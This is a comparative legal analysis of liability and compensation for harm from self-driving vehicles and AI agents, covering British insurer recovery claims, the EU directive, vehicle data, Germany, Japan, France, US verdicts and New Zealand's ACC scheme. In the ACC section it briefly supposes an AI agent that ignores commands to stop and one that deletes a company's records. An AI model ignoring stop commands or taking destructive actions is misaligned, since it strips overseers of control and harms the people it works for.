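Ministers are considering two other changes that could help insurers. The Office for Product Safety and Standards is consulting on new product safety rules. Sheridan (2026), in *Tightening the net*, points out that these may create a separate strict liability claim for people harmed by unsafe products, under section 41 of the 1987 Act. The final rules will determine whether that claim covers self-driving vehicles, which have their own approval system. The government also promised in its October 2026 budget to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber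 breaches. That could matter if someone hacked a taxi and made it crash, because the hacker would probably be unable to repay the insurer. But the pledge is a single bullet point in a 166-page document, and Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, notes that it leaves unclear whether ministers have civil claims in mind.

### The European Union's new directive

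The European Union has already made many of the changes the Law Commission is proposing. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. CMS's *Product Liability reform* highlights the directive's presumptions and its rules on disclosure of evidence.

Under the directive, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible may ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer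 can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, though member states may restrict it. But a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a later update under its control introduced the defect. Insurers can use all these rules because the directive allows claims by someone who has taken over the victim's rights.

The directive would not help the company in Case B. It compensates only individuals for destroyed or corrupted data, and it excludes data used professionally.

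The directive also does not apply to accidents in Great Britain. Northern Ireland is due to adopt it by 9 December, but the 2018 Act does not extend there. An insurer suing over a crash in Munich could therefore use the directive to obtain a court order for the manufacturer's evidence and rely on a presumption if needed, but those rules would not be available to an insurer suing the same manufacturer over an identical crash in Manchester.

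### Getting the vehicle's data

After a crash between ordinary cars, insurers rely heavily on what the drivers tell them. A driverless taxi may have been empty, or its passengers may have been looking at their phones, so the vehicle's records will have to replace much of this testimony. The Department for Transport expects vehicles to keep three kinds of records, partly under guidelines being drawn up through the United Nations body that sets international vehicle rules.

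| Record | Likely contents | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | When the vehicle started and stopped driving itself, made an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision; when a human braked, accelerated or steered | Establishing whether section 2 applies |
| Detailed data stored after a collision | Sensor data, the vehicle's movements, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the software requested | Working out what the software did, and sometimes why |
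| Event data recorder, already in many cars | Speed, braking, acceleration and airbag deployment just before, during and after the crash | Reconstructing the collision |

The timestamps will often be enough to decide whether the insurer owes the cyclist anything, but proving a defect takes more evidence. The detailed data might show that the taxi's sensors picked up the trailer and that the software sent the braking command too late. The insurer would still need the manufacturer's own files to find out whether the manufacturer had ever tested the software with trailers, or whether another company's software would have braked in time.

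The draft guidelines do not say how long anyone must keep the data. The Law Commissions recommended 39 months, which covers the three years an injured person normally has to sue plus three months to retrieve the records. The government is considering making this compulsory. That period would work well enough for the victim's claim, but the insurer's claim against the manufacturer can come much later. If the cyclist sues just before the three years are up and settles two years after that, the insurer has until about seven years after the accident to sue the manufacturer, which could lawfully have deleted the data by then. An injured child has even longer, because the three years do not start until the child turns 18. Insurers can protect themselves by asking for a copy soon after the accident, if they have a right to one.

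Insurers currently have no right to vehicle data under the self-driving legislation. The Law Commissions recommended that anyone who controls a vehicle's data should have a duty to disclose it to insurers who need it to decide claims fairly and accurately. Parliament left this duty out of the 2024 Act, but allowed the government to include data sharing in the conditions for authorising vehicles and licensing operators. The Department for Transport says it accepts the recommendation, but has committed only to "consider" making disclosure compulsory. Without a duty, insurers would have to negotiate access with manufacturers and obtain policyholders' agreement, perhaps through the terms of the policy.

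The Department for Transport reports that manufacturers generally support sharing data to determine liability, but insist that the amount be proportionate. Some of the data may be commercially sensitive, and the industry wants guidance on getting consent from the people whose journeys the data record. Insurers want more data than manufacturers would like to share, and have pressed for location data, which they say Germany already requires. They are also interested in using vehicle data to set premiums and to investigate crashes between other vehicles that a self-driving vehicle may have caused.

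The privacy objection is reasonable when insurers want data for pricing, since a log of someone's journeys reveals a lot about them. It is much weaker after a collision, when the insurer needs only the record of a few minutes' driving. The manufacturer also has an obvious conflict of interest, because it would be deciding how much evidence to give a company that may sue it.

*What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (Allchorne, 2026), written for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, recommends that insurers avoid requesting more than core data sets if possible. This makes sense for an insurer that wants to pay victims promptly and stay on good terms with manufacturers, but it makes a defect harder to prove. The insurer could get more evidence by suing, because English court rules generally require both sides to disclose relevant documents. However, it usually has to decide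 whether the claim is worth the expense before it sees the best evidence.

The government has not settled any of this yet. Its call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, and the Welsh Government later said the responses were under review. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* expected further consultations during 2026 on how long companies must keep data and when they must disclose it. By early December the government did not appear to have published its response.

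### Whether insurers will sue manufacturers

Goudkamp expects insurers to use section 5 mainly against other drivers, and there are good reasons to agree. An insurer that blames a human driver can rely on a century of case law about careless driving. The driver will usually have compulsory insurance, so their insurer can pay, and the taxi's sensors may have recorded the driver's mistake. A claim against the manufacturer involves unsettled law and evidence that the manufacturer holds. If the insurer can recover the whole loss from a driver who was only partly to blame, it has even less reason to pursue the manufacturer.

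The cost of suing will also put insurers off. Suppose an insurer has paid the cyclist £100,000 and thinks it has a 40% chance of proving a defect. Each side would spend £80,000 on lawyers and experts, and the loser would pay for both. The insurer has a 40% chance of gaining £100,000, worth £40,000 on average, and a 60% chance of losing £160,000, which costs £96,000 on average, so it would be better off not suing. With these figures, a claim is worth bringing only if it exceeds £240,000.

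Payments for the most serious injuries are far larger than that. A person who needs lifelong care after a brain injury may receive several million pounds, and the insurer would seriously consider a claim against the manufacturer even with a poor chance of winning. Insurers can also combine claims. If the same flaw caused ten crashes costing £100,000 each, one successful test case could lead the manufacturer to settle all ten. Software makes shared flaws more likely than in ordinary cars, because every vehicle running the same version has the same flaws. An insurer that covers a whole fleet would see the pattern, whereas ten separate victims probably would not. This is a strong argument for giving the claim to insurers, and the best one, but it depends on their getting enough data to see that the crashes had the same cause.

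No figures appear to have been published on how often British motor insurers recover money from vehicle manufacturers, even for conventional cars. Goudkamp's observation that product liability claims rarely succeed in the United Kingdom suggests that the number is small. There have been no recoveries for self-driving vehicles yet. Under present law, insurers will probably absorb the cost of most ordinary crashes that they cannot blame on another driver, and sue manufacturers mainly over very serious injuries and repeated failures. The Law Commission's proposals and a firm duty to disclose data would both make claims against manufacturers more common.

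Insurers and manufacturers might also agree to avoid lawsuits. British motor insurers once had "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each paid for the damage to its own customer's car and did not seek repayment from the other. A manufacturer could promise to reimburse a fixed share of every claim involving its vehicles, whatever the cause. Both sides would save legal costs, and the manufacturer would keep its test records private. Unlike a lump sum, this arrangement would make the manufacturer pay more if its vehicles crashed more often. No such agreement between British insurers and the makers of self-driving vehicles appears to be public.

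With robotaxis, the manufacturer may also be the insurer's customer, because the same company can build the driving system, run the fleet and buy the insurance. The Department for Transport expects operators of driverless vehicles to insure them under fleet policies. An insurer would have little reason to sue its own customer, but it could raise the premium after a run of crashes without having to prove a defect. When the manufacturer is a separate company, the motor insurer may in practice be claiming against another insurer, because the department also expects the companies responsible for self-driving systems to insure their own liabilities. The manufacturer would then bear the cost mainly through its next premium.

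## How other countries divide the cost of self-driving crashes

Germany, Japan and France protect victims through older kinds of law than Britain's. They hold the vehicle's owner or driver liable on terms so strict that the liability insurer nearly always has to pay, and they leave the insurer to seek reimbursement from the manufacturer. Most injured Americans have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, but they can directly sue the company that built the driving system.

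### Germany

Suppose the driverless taxi hits the cyclist in Munich. Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the vehicle's keeper, usually the person or company that owns and runs it, strictly liable for injury and property damage arising from its operation. The keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure, an extraordinary external event such as a landslide. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that a software error does not normally count, because it is part of the risk of running the vehicle. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

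If the vehicle has a driver, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. A driverless vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who watches it from outside and can switch it off. The law does not presume that the supervisor was at fault, so a claimant has to prove that the supervisor was careless.

Germany caps the keeper's strict liability, and doubled the cap for automated driving to €10 million for personal injury. Victims whose losses exceed the cap have to prove that someone was at fault to recover the rest. Britain has no limit for injuries, though the difference would matter only in a disaster, such as a crash involving a full bus.

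German insurers have trouble recovering money from manufacturers, and British insurers expect the same trouble. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, German recovery claims are often slow and often fail, because the insurer cannot prove a specific breach of duty and has limited access to the vehicle's data. German law requires highly automated cars to record their position, when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over, but these records, like the British timestamps, do little to prove a defect.

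The research service relies on a legal journal for this account and gives no figures. The account also cannot be based on much experience with driverless vehicles, because Germany had not licensed any for regular operation by April 2026. But Germany has had strict keeper liability for over a century, and its lawyers regard the claim against the manufacturer as the main unsolved problem.

### Japan

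Article 3 of Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act covers anyone who puts a vehicle into operation for their own benefit, normally the owner of a private car or the company running a taxi. They are liable for injuries unless they prove three things: that they and the driver took proper care, that the victim or someone else was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. A taxi company whose software failed could not prove the third, so it would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong.

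Article 3 covers only death and injury, so the cyclist would have to prove fault under Japan's Civil Code to recover the cost of the bicycle. For the broken leg, the cyclist can claim directly from the compulsory insurer, but only up to fixed limits. The limits are ¥30 million for a death and ¥40 million for the most severe disabilities. Many owners buy voluntary insurance to cover damages above these limits.

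In March 2018 a study group at Japan's transport ministry considered whether automated vehicles needed a different rule. Its options included making manufacturers contribute in advance to the compulsory insurance and making the supplier of the driving system liable without fault. The group preferred to keep Article 3 and make insurers' recovery claims against manufacturers more effective, partly through data recorders and cooperation between the two industries. It was planning for the period up to about 2025, during which it expected automated vehicles to be a small minority on the roads.

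This was a sensible choice for victims, because it kept a rule that already worked. But how much the manufacturer paid then depended on recovery claims by insurers, who had little practice in bringing them. Insurers may also struggle to use Japan's Product Liability Act against a company that supplied only software, because the Act covers only tangible goods.

### France

France is the most generous of these countries to people outside the vehicle. Under the Badinter law of 5 July 1985, the cyclist only has to show that the taxi was "involved" in the accident. This test is looser than causation, and a vehicle can be involved without touching anyone. The cyclist claims against the driver or the keeper, whose insurer pays, and neither can avoid liability by pleading force majeure or blaming a third party.

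The victim's own carelessness rarely affects compensation for an injury. Even a cyclist riding at night without lights would receive full compensation, because victims lose their claim only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Victims under 16 or over 70 lose it only if they deliberately sought the harm. The insurer must make an offer within eight months of an accident that injured someone, and owes extra interest if it is late.

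Drivers are less well protected than other victims. In France, a driver's own fault can reduce or defeat the claim, and a driver hurt in a crash with no other vehicle generally cannot claim from the car's liability insurer. Strict liability in Germany and Japan also excludes the driver. The British Act gives drivers more protection, since someone in the driving seat can claim if the car was driving itself.

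The French government's order of 14 April 2021 on automated driving deals with criminal liability and did not change who compensates the victim. The driver is not criminally responsible for what the vehicle does while the system is properly in control, but the manufacturer can be guilty of unintentional killing or injury during that time if it was at fault. France thus compensates victims through motor insurance and uses prosecution to put some direct pressure on manufacturers. The insurer can try to recover what it paid, but it has to prove a defect or fault, as in Germany.

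### The United States

Several American states treat the driving system as the driver, but this has limited effect. Florida's statute, in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, deems an engaged system to be the vehicle's operator "for purposes of this chapter", which covers traffic law. This helps to decide who ran a red light, but not who must compensate an injured cyclist, and the system has no money of its own to pay compensation. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported decision by a Florida court on injuries from fully autonomous vehicles.

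In 2016 the Michigan Legislature adopted a similar rule for traffic offences and also addressed who pays for crashes. A manufacturer that runs an automated fleet under the state's SAVE programme must insure every vehicle. It must also "assume liability for each incident" in which the driving system is at fault, subject to Michigan's no-fault motor insurance law. The law therefore names the liable party in advance, but someone still has to show that the system was at fault. Another section protects manufacturers from liability for modifications that other people make without the manufacturer's consent.

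Elsewhere, an injured person usually has to prove negligence or a product defect. US states do try to ensure there is money to pay successful claims. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) counts 38 states with liability coverage rules for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

### Waymo's insurance claims

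Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, both develops its driving system and runs the taxis. A cyclist hit by one can sue Waymo directly, so no insurer has to bring a claim to recover the cost from the developer.

Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes how the reinsurer Swiss Re compared the frequency of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with a human benchmark for the same distance. Swiss Re built the benchmark from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. It also compared the driverless cars with cars from 2018 to 2021 that had features such as automatic emergency braking.

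| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

These differences are large, and insurance claims are a good measure in one respect, because they mostly leave out crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car and was plainly to blame. But Waymo was a partner in the research as well as its subject. With only two injury claims, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 28% of the human rate, which would still be a big improvement. Both claims were still open when Waymo published the results, and the comparison doesn't measure how much claims cost.

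Insurers have been cautious about relying on Waymo's record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, finds Waymo's crash data promising but narrow, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently.

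Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives statistical reasons for this caution. Jang analysed 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles and calculated how much weight an insurer should give each city's own record, rather than the average across cities, when setting a price there. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 means using only the average and 1 means using only the city's record. More than 90% of the miles came from three metropolitan areas, and each software release can change the risk.

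Waymo may drive safely because it bears the cost of its own crashes. The claims data fit that explanation but cannot test it, because there is no similar company without liability to compare it with. Strong pressure from regulators could also explain its safety. Waymo suspended freeway driving in November 2026 after California imposed new restrictions (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*). Losing access to freeways may cost a robotaxi company far more than settling a few injury claims.

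PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners will provide both fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich. If one insurer carries both policies, a recovery claim against Waymo would only move the loss from one policy to the other.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

The most important American verdict so far involved a car that still needed a driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

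In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of this. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million (Electrek, 2026). Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial. According to Fortune (2025), McGee settled separately with the victims, and Tesla maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

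Trial judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument seems weak, because a company's conduct can deserve punishment even if someone else contributed more to the accident. The size of the award is easier to attack. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). With that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million, nearly three times the settlement it turned down.

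The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending after filing a brief in July, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The victims have therefore waited more than seven years for a final decision on what Tesla owes them, whereas a French insurer would have had to make them an offer within eight months.

The verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits. In June 2026 it settled a case over a pedestrian's death, and in September it settled one over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) says Tesla has been settling cases faster since the verdict, and puts the total sought in similar lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion. The terms of the September settlement are confidential, so other claimants and insurers learn little from it about what went wrong.

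The verdict's effect on the safety of Tesla's cars is harder to judge. Tesla had already strengthened Autopilot's driver warnings in a December 2023 recall, after a federal safety investigation and well before the trial. The victims' lawyers also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers, so the verdict may discourage exaggerated marketing as much as it encourages better engineering.

A British insurer could not threaten Tesla with anything similar. Under section 5 it can recover no more than the manufacturer owed the victim, and English courts hardly ever award punitive damages in accident cases. The British Act would not have covered this crash anyway, because Autopilot needs a driver to watch the road.

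### Fewer injuries and larger verdicts

Insurers in the United States worry that a few very large jury awards, which the industry calls "nuclear verdicts," could cancel out the savings from safer driving. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warned in October that lower injury rates may not curb robotaxi losses in American courts. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which asks the appeal court to reverse the Tesla verdict.

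The Swiss Re figures make this fear reasonable. If the 26 injury claims expected from human drivers had cost $100,000 each, they would have totaled $2.6 million. Waymo's two claims would match that total if they averaged $1.3 million, and a single award the size of Tesla's $43 million share would be more than 16 times that total. Juries may well be harsher on a large technology company than on a distracted driver.

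Occasional huge awards have mixed effects on deterrence. They give a developer a strong reason to prevent failures that would anger a jury, including those too rare to affect its ordinary insurance costs. But a developer that cannot predict which crashes will lead to such awards may spend its money on lawyers and early settlements instead of safety. In Germany, Japan and France, insurers pay fairly predictable sums, but little of the cost may reach the manufacturer, which would weaken deterrence.

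| Country | Whom the victim claims from | What the victim must prove | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The vehicle's insurer | A listed vehicle was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | The motor insurer, unless it proves its case against the manufacturer or another driver |
| Germany | The keeper or the keeper's insurer | The harm arose from the vehicle's operation | Usually the keeper's insurer, because recovery from manufacturers often fails |
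| Japan | The person operating the vehicle for their own benefit, or the compulsory insurer up to a limit | The vehicle's operation caused the injury; for property damage, fault | The operator's insurers, unless they recover from the manufacturer |
| France | The driver or keeper, through the insurer | The vehicle was involved in the accident | The insurer, unless it proves a defect or fault |
| United States | The driver, the operator or the manufacturer, often through a lawsuit | In most cases, carelessness or a defect | Whoever loses or settles, usually with an insurer's help; the developer if it also runs the fleet |

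## New Zealand's accident compensation scheme

In Germany, Japan and France, an injured person's compensation still depends on somebody being liable for the accident. New Zealand dropped that requirement in 1974. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), pays for almost every accidental injury in the country, including injuries to tourists. In return, injured people cannot sue for compensation.

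### The Woodhouse report

The scheme began with a royal commission led by a judge, Owen Woodhouse. Its report, *Compensation for Personal Injury in New Zealand* (Woodhouse, Bockett and Parsons, 1967), proposed five principles: community responsibility, comprehensive entitlement, complete rehabilitation, real compensation and administrative efficiency. The commissioners argued that activities everyone benefits from, such as driving and factory work, injure a predictable number of people every year, so everyone should share the cost. Comprehensive entitlement meant that people with the same injury should get the same help, regardless of how they were injured.

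According to Simler (2015), in the English judgment *Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, the commissioners thought that fault was an illogical basis for compensation, that negligence claims had erratic and capricious results, and that litigation hindered recovery. They also found that the old system spent as much as NZ$40 on administration and other charges for every NZ$60 that reached successful claimants. They therefore recommended abolishing the right to sue, so that individual liability would "disappear in favour of national responsibility".

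Parliament passed the first Act in 1972. The scheme initially covered workers and people hurt by motor vehicles, and Parliament then extended it to everyone else. It now operates under the *Accident Compensation Act 2001*.

### What counts as an injury by accident

Suppose the warehouse in Case A is in Auckland. To get help, the visitor has to show a personal injury caused by an accident. Personal injury includes death, physical injury and any mental injury that results from a physical one. An accident is usually a specific event in which an external force acts on the body, so being hit by a machine qualifies. The visitor doesn't have to show why the machine moved or whether the developer or the warehouse company was to blame.

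The scheme does not cover most illness. The Act excludes harm caused by disease, infection or a gradual process unless it results from work, medical treatment or an injury that is already covered.

Under the scheme's separate rules for medical treatment, a patient is covered for an injury caused by treatment from a registered health professional, unless the injury was a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. Treatment includes diagnosis and the failure of any "equipment, device, or tool", so a patient injured because a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnostic system should be covered.

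Someone who follows a chatbot's advice at home is not receiving treatment from a health professional, so they are covered only if an accident caused their injury. A person who eats a poisonous mushroom because a chatbot wrongly said it was edible is covered, because the Act counts swallowing a fungus as an accident. Ignoring the early symptoms of cancer on a chatbot's advice is not an accident, so the resulting harm is not covered.

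### What the visitor receives

ACC pays all or part of the cost of treatment. After the first week off work, it also pays 80% of the person's earnings, up to a maximum that rose to NZ$2,466.20 a week in July 2026 (Libatique, 2026, *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*). If the visitor earns NZ$1,500 a week and misses ten weeks of work, ACC pays NZ$1,200 a week for nine of them, or NZ$10,800 of the NZ$15,000 in lost earnings.

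ACC can pay a lump sum to a person left with a serious permanent impairment, based on a medical assessment of its severity. It does not pay separately for pain and suffering. For the worst injuries, ACC can also pay for personal care and for changes to the person's home or car, sometimes for decades.

### The bar on suing

The visitor cannot sue anyone for the missing NZ$4,200. Section 317 bars claims in New Zealand courts for damages arising "directly or indirectly" from an injury that the Act covers. The bar applies even if a covered person chooses not to claim from ACC or is not entitled to any payment. It does not extend to property, so the visitor could sue over a laptop crushed in the same accident.

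The bar protects even people who injure others deliberately. *Supreme Court upholds statutory bar on compensation for abused airforce staffer* (Dierick, 2023) reports a case in which the bar blocked a claim for compensation for assaults and the mental injuries they caused.

Section 319 still allows one kind of claim, in which an injured person seeks exemplary (punitive) damages for outrageous conduct. In a 2010 case brought by Susan Couch, whom a man on parole had nearly killed during a robbery, the Supreme Court ruled that in negligence cases these damages are available only against defendants who knowingly risked injuring someone.

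A developer might therefore have to pay if it released an agent after its own tests showed that the agent ignored commands to stop. A developer that never ran the tests would probably not have to, so the rule gives a careless company a reason not to look for problems. New Zealand courts also keep punitive damages modest, so a developer there does not realistically face an award like the $200 million against Tesla.

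### Who pays for the scheme

ACC keeps five separate accounts, and money from one cannot subsidise another.

| Account | Injuries it pays for | Who funds it | What the charge depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Injuries at work | Employers and self-employed people | Earnings, the industry's risk and, for some payers, their own claims record |
| Motor Vehicle | Injuries caused by moving vehicles on the road | Vehicle owners, through licence fees and a petrol levy | The type of vehicle and the petrol it uses |
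| Earners' | Other injuries to people with earnings | Earners | Earnings |
| Non-Earners' | Other injuries to people without earnings, such as children | Taxpayers | Parliament's decision |
| Treatment Injury | Injuries caused by medical treatment | The Earners' and Non-Earners' Accounts | Nothing that hospitals or doctors do |

The current earners' levy is 1.75% of earnings up to NZ$156,641, according to Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk* (2026), so nobody pays more than about NZ$2,740 a year. The Act would let ACC charge hospitals and doctors for treatment injuries, but Simler noted in 2015 that the government had not made the necessary regulations.

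Only the Work levy varies with the payer's own past claims, a method called experience rating that the Act permits. ACC can also seek a safety audit of an employer whose workers get hurt far more often than those of similar businesses, and a bad result can raise that employer's levy. But these rules concern injuries to the employer's own workers. If the visitor in Case A had a job but was there on a day off, the Earners' Account would pay. If the visitor was a courier making a delivery, the Work Account would pay, and the claim could count against the courier firm. Neither injury would affect what the warehouse company or the developer pays.

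Driverless vehicles fit into the scheme without a special rule. The Act defines a motor vehicle injury mainly by the movement of a vehicle, so a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi would have cover, and vehicle owners as a group would pay. A developer that owned its taxis would pay the same levies as other owners. The government could charge it more if its taxis proved dangerous, because regulations can classify vehicles and their owners by risk. Between 2015 and 2019, ACC charged car owners partly according to the safety of their make and model. That gave buyers a reason to choose safer cars, but it affected manufacturers only through their sales. No New Zealand court appears to have decided how the scheme applies to an automated vehicle or an AI agent.

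### What the scheme costs

ACC receives more than two million claims a year in a country of a little over five million people. ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows a deficit of NZ$1.5 billion for the year to June 2025, down from NZ$7.2 billion the year before. Payments had more than doubled in ten years and would double again in six at the recent rate of growth. The board called the performance "unacceptable" and blamed slower rehabilitation, more expensive services and court rulings that had widened the scheme's cover.

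ACC estimates the future cost of existing claims at about NZ$63.6 billion and has set aside about NZ$53.8 billion, or about 85% of that, according to Insurance Business' *ACC discloses turnaround plan analysis and board decision process*. The shortfall is in the accounts funded by earners and taxpayers, while the Work and Motor Vehicle Accounts have more than they need.

Results have improved since the year to June 2025. According to RNZ's *ACC's plan to avoid $26 billion deficit* (2026), ACC adopted a plan to avoid a possible NZ$26 billion deficit, partly by hiring more case managers and helping people with less serious injuries stop relying on long-term payments. ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026) gives a deficit of NZ$62 million for the financial year to that point. Better rehabilitation helped cut the estimated cost of future payments by NZ$652 million.

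### What a manufacturer pays

If the developer in Case A is a New Zealand company, it pays a Work levy as an employer. That levy depends on its payroll, its industry and perhaps injuries to its own staff. It does not change with the number of other people the developer's agents injure. A Californian developer with no staff or vehicles in New Zealand pays no levy. If a flaw in its agent injured 100 people in New Zealand at a cost of NZ$5 million, local levy payers and taxpayers would pay all of it.

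ACC also has little chance of recovering the compensation it pays. A British motor insurer has its own claim against the manufacturer, but ACC has to rely on the injured person's rights. Section 321 lets ACC require someone who can sue "in New Zealand or elsewhere" to do so or to assign the claim to ACC. But section 317 removes the right to sue for compensation over almost every injury in New Zealand, so the injured person usually has no claim to assign.

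Suing in the manufacturer's own country does not necessarily avoid the bar. DePuy made hip implants in England. Three New Zealanders who had received them in New Zealand sued the company in the English High Court, alleging that the implants were defective. The court had already decided that New Zealand law governed the claims. The claimants' expert witness, David Goddard, argued that the bar should not protect a company for what it did overseas, because such a company contributes nothing to the scheme and would receive a windfall.

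Simler rejected this argument and ruled against the claimants. The scheme applies to an injury regardless of who caused it, and nothing in the Act makes the bar depend on where the manufacturer acted. She also cited a 1998 Australian case in which a New Zealander with a cancer caused by asbestos sued two companies that had supplied the asbestos from New South Wales. The Australian court held that the New Zealand scheme had extinguished the claim. New Zealand's High Court reached the same conclusion as Simler in another case against DePuy in 2016, according to vLex's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury*.

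Simler's reading of the Act is convincing, but Goddard was right that overseas manufacturers get a windfall. They can sell a dangerous product in New Zealand without contributing to the scheme, while local manufacturers contribute through their payroll and taxes. The courts can't correct that if Parliament has not given ACC a right to recover the cost.

Section 321 is more useful when a New Zealander is hurt abroad. Residents normally keep their cover while travelling, so ACC would help a tourist from Auckland who was hit by a Waymo taxi in San Francisco. Californian law would probably govern a lawsuit there. ACC could require the tourist to sue Waymo or hand the claim over to ACC, and could deduct any settlement from what it pays.

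The bar also means that a manufacturer benefits if the scheme covers the person suing it. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2021) considered a claim against the drug company Roche by a man who blamed the acne medicine Roaccutane for his injuries. The Court of Appeal had thrown out his claim for compensation because it thought the Act covered those injuries. The Supreme Court held that courts could not decide whether the Act covered them while he could challenge ACC's decision through the scheme's reviews and appeals. Someone injured by an AI product might likewise have to finish disputing cover with ACC before suing the developer.

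### Lost records and mental harm

The scheme does not cover the company in Case B, because deleting £100,000 worth of records injures nobody. The company would have to sue the developer or the deployer, and would face the same difficulties as elsewhere, including the courts' reluctance to compensate pure economic loss. It might argue that the deletion damaged its property. In *Dixon v R* (2015), the Supreme Court held that digital files were property. But that was a criminal case about computer misuse, and a court might not apply it to a negligence claim.

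Mental harm is a more awkward gap, because it is one of the more likely injuries from conversational AI. The Act generally covers mental injury only when it results from a physical injury, and neither exception would cover someone who develops delusions after months of talking to a chatbot. One exception is for victims of certain crimes, mainly sexual offences, but it requires an act by "another person", which a chatbot is not. The other is for a sudden event at work that could be expected to cause mental injury to people generally, and months of conversation are not a sudden event.

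The work exception also leaves a gap for remote supervisors. If a machine crushes the visitor in Case A, an employee standing nearby who suffers a mental injury has cover, but a supervisor who suffers one while watching on a monitor in another building does not, because the Act expressly excludes events seen on closed-circuit television. As companies use agents to run more equipment, more of the people responsible for it may be watching on screens.

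People without cover can still sue, so the chatbot user could claim compensation from the developer, though proving that the conversations caused the delusions would be difficult. A developer can therefore face a full claim for damages if its chatbot causes a breakdown, but not if the chatbot's mistake about a mushroom destroys someone's liver. This distinction makes little sense as a way of encouraging safety. Parliament drew the line between physical and mental injury to limit what ACC pays, and the limits on lawsuits follow the same line.

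### For and against the scheme

Defenders of the scheme point first to its speed. ACC must normally decide a simple claim within 21 days, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats the person as having cover. The victims of the Tesla crash in Florida, by contrast, are still waiting after more than seven years. The scheme also helps people who have nobody to sue. Many accidents happen at home or during sport, and *Two million injury claims hit ACC in a single year* (Libatique, 2026) reports that road injuries made up less than 2% of claims in 2025, though each cost nearly ten times as much as a sports injury.

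The scheme is also cheaper to run than a system of lawsuits, because nobody has to investigate whose fault an accident was. That saving would be especially large for AI agents. The visitor in Case A would not have to choose whether to sue the model maker, the cloud provider or the deployer, or pay an expert to read the agent's logs.

One objection is that the scheme treats injury more generously than illness. A warehouse worker who breaks their back in a fall receives 80% of their earnings, while one disabled by a stroke will usually have to rely on much lower welfare benefits. Woodhouse's supporters reply that the scheme should be extended to illness, not replaced by lawsuits. *Woodhouse Report 22 years on* describes his view that injury and illness are both social problems for which the community should take responsibility. This position is consistent but expensive, and a scheme already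 short of nearly NZ$10 billion is unlikely to take on the cost of illness soon.

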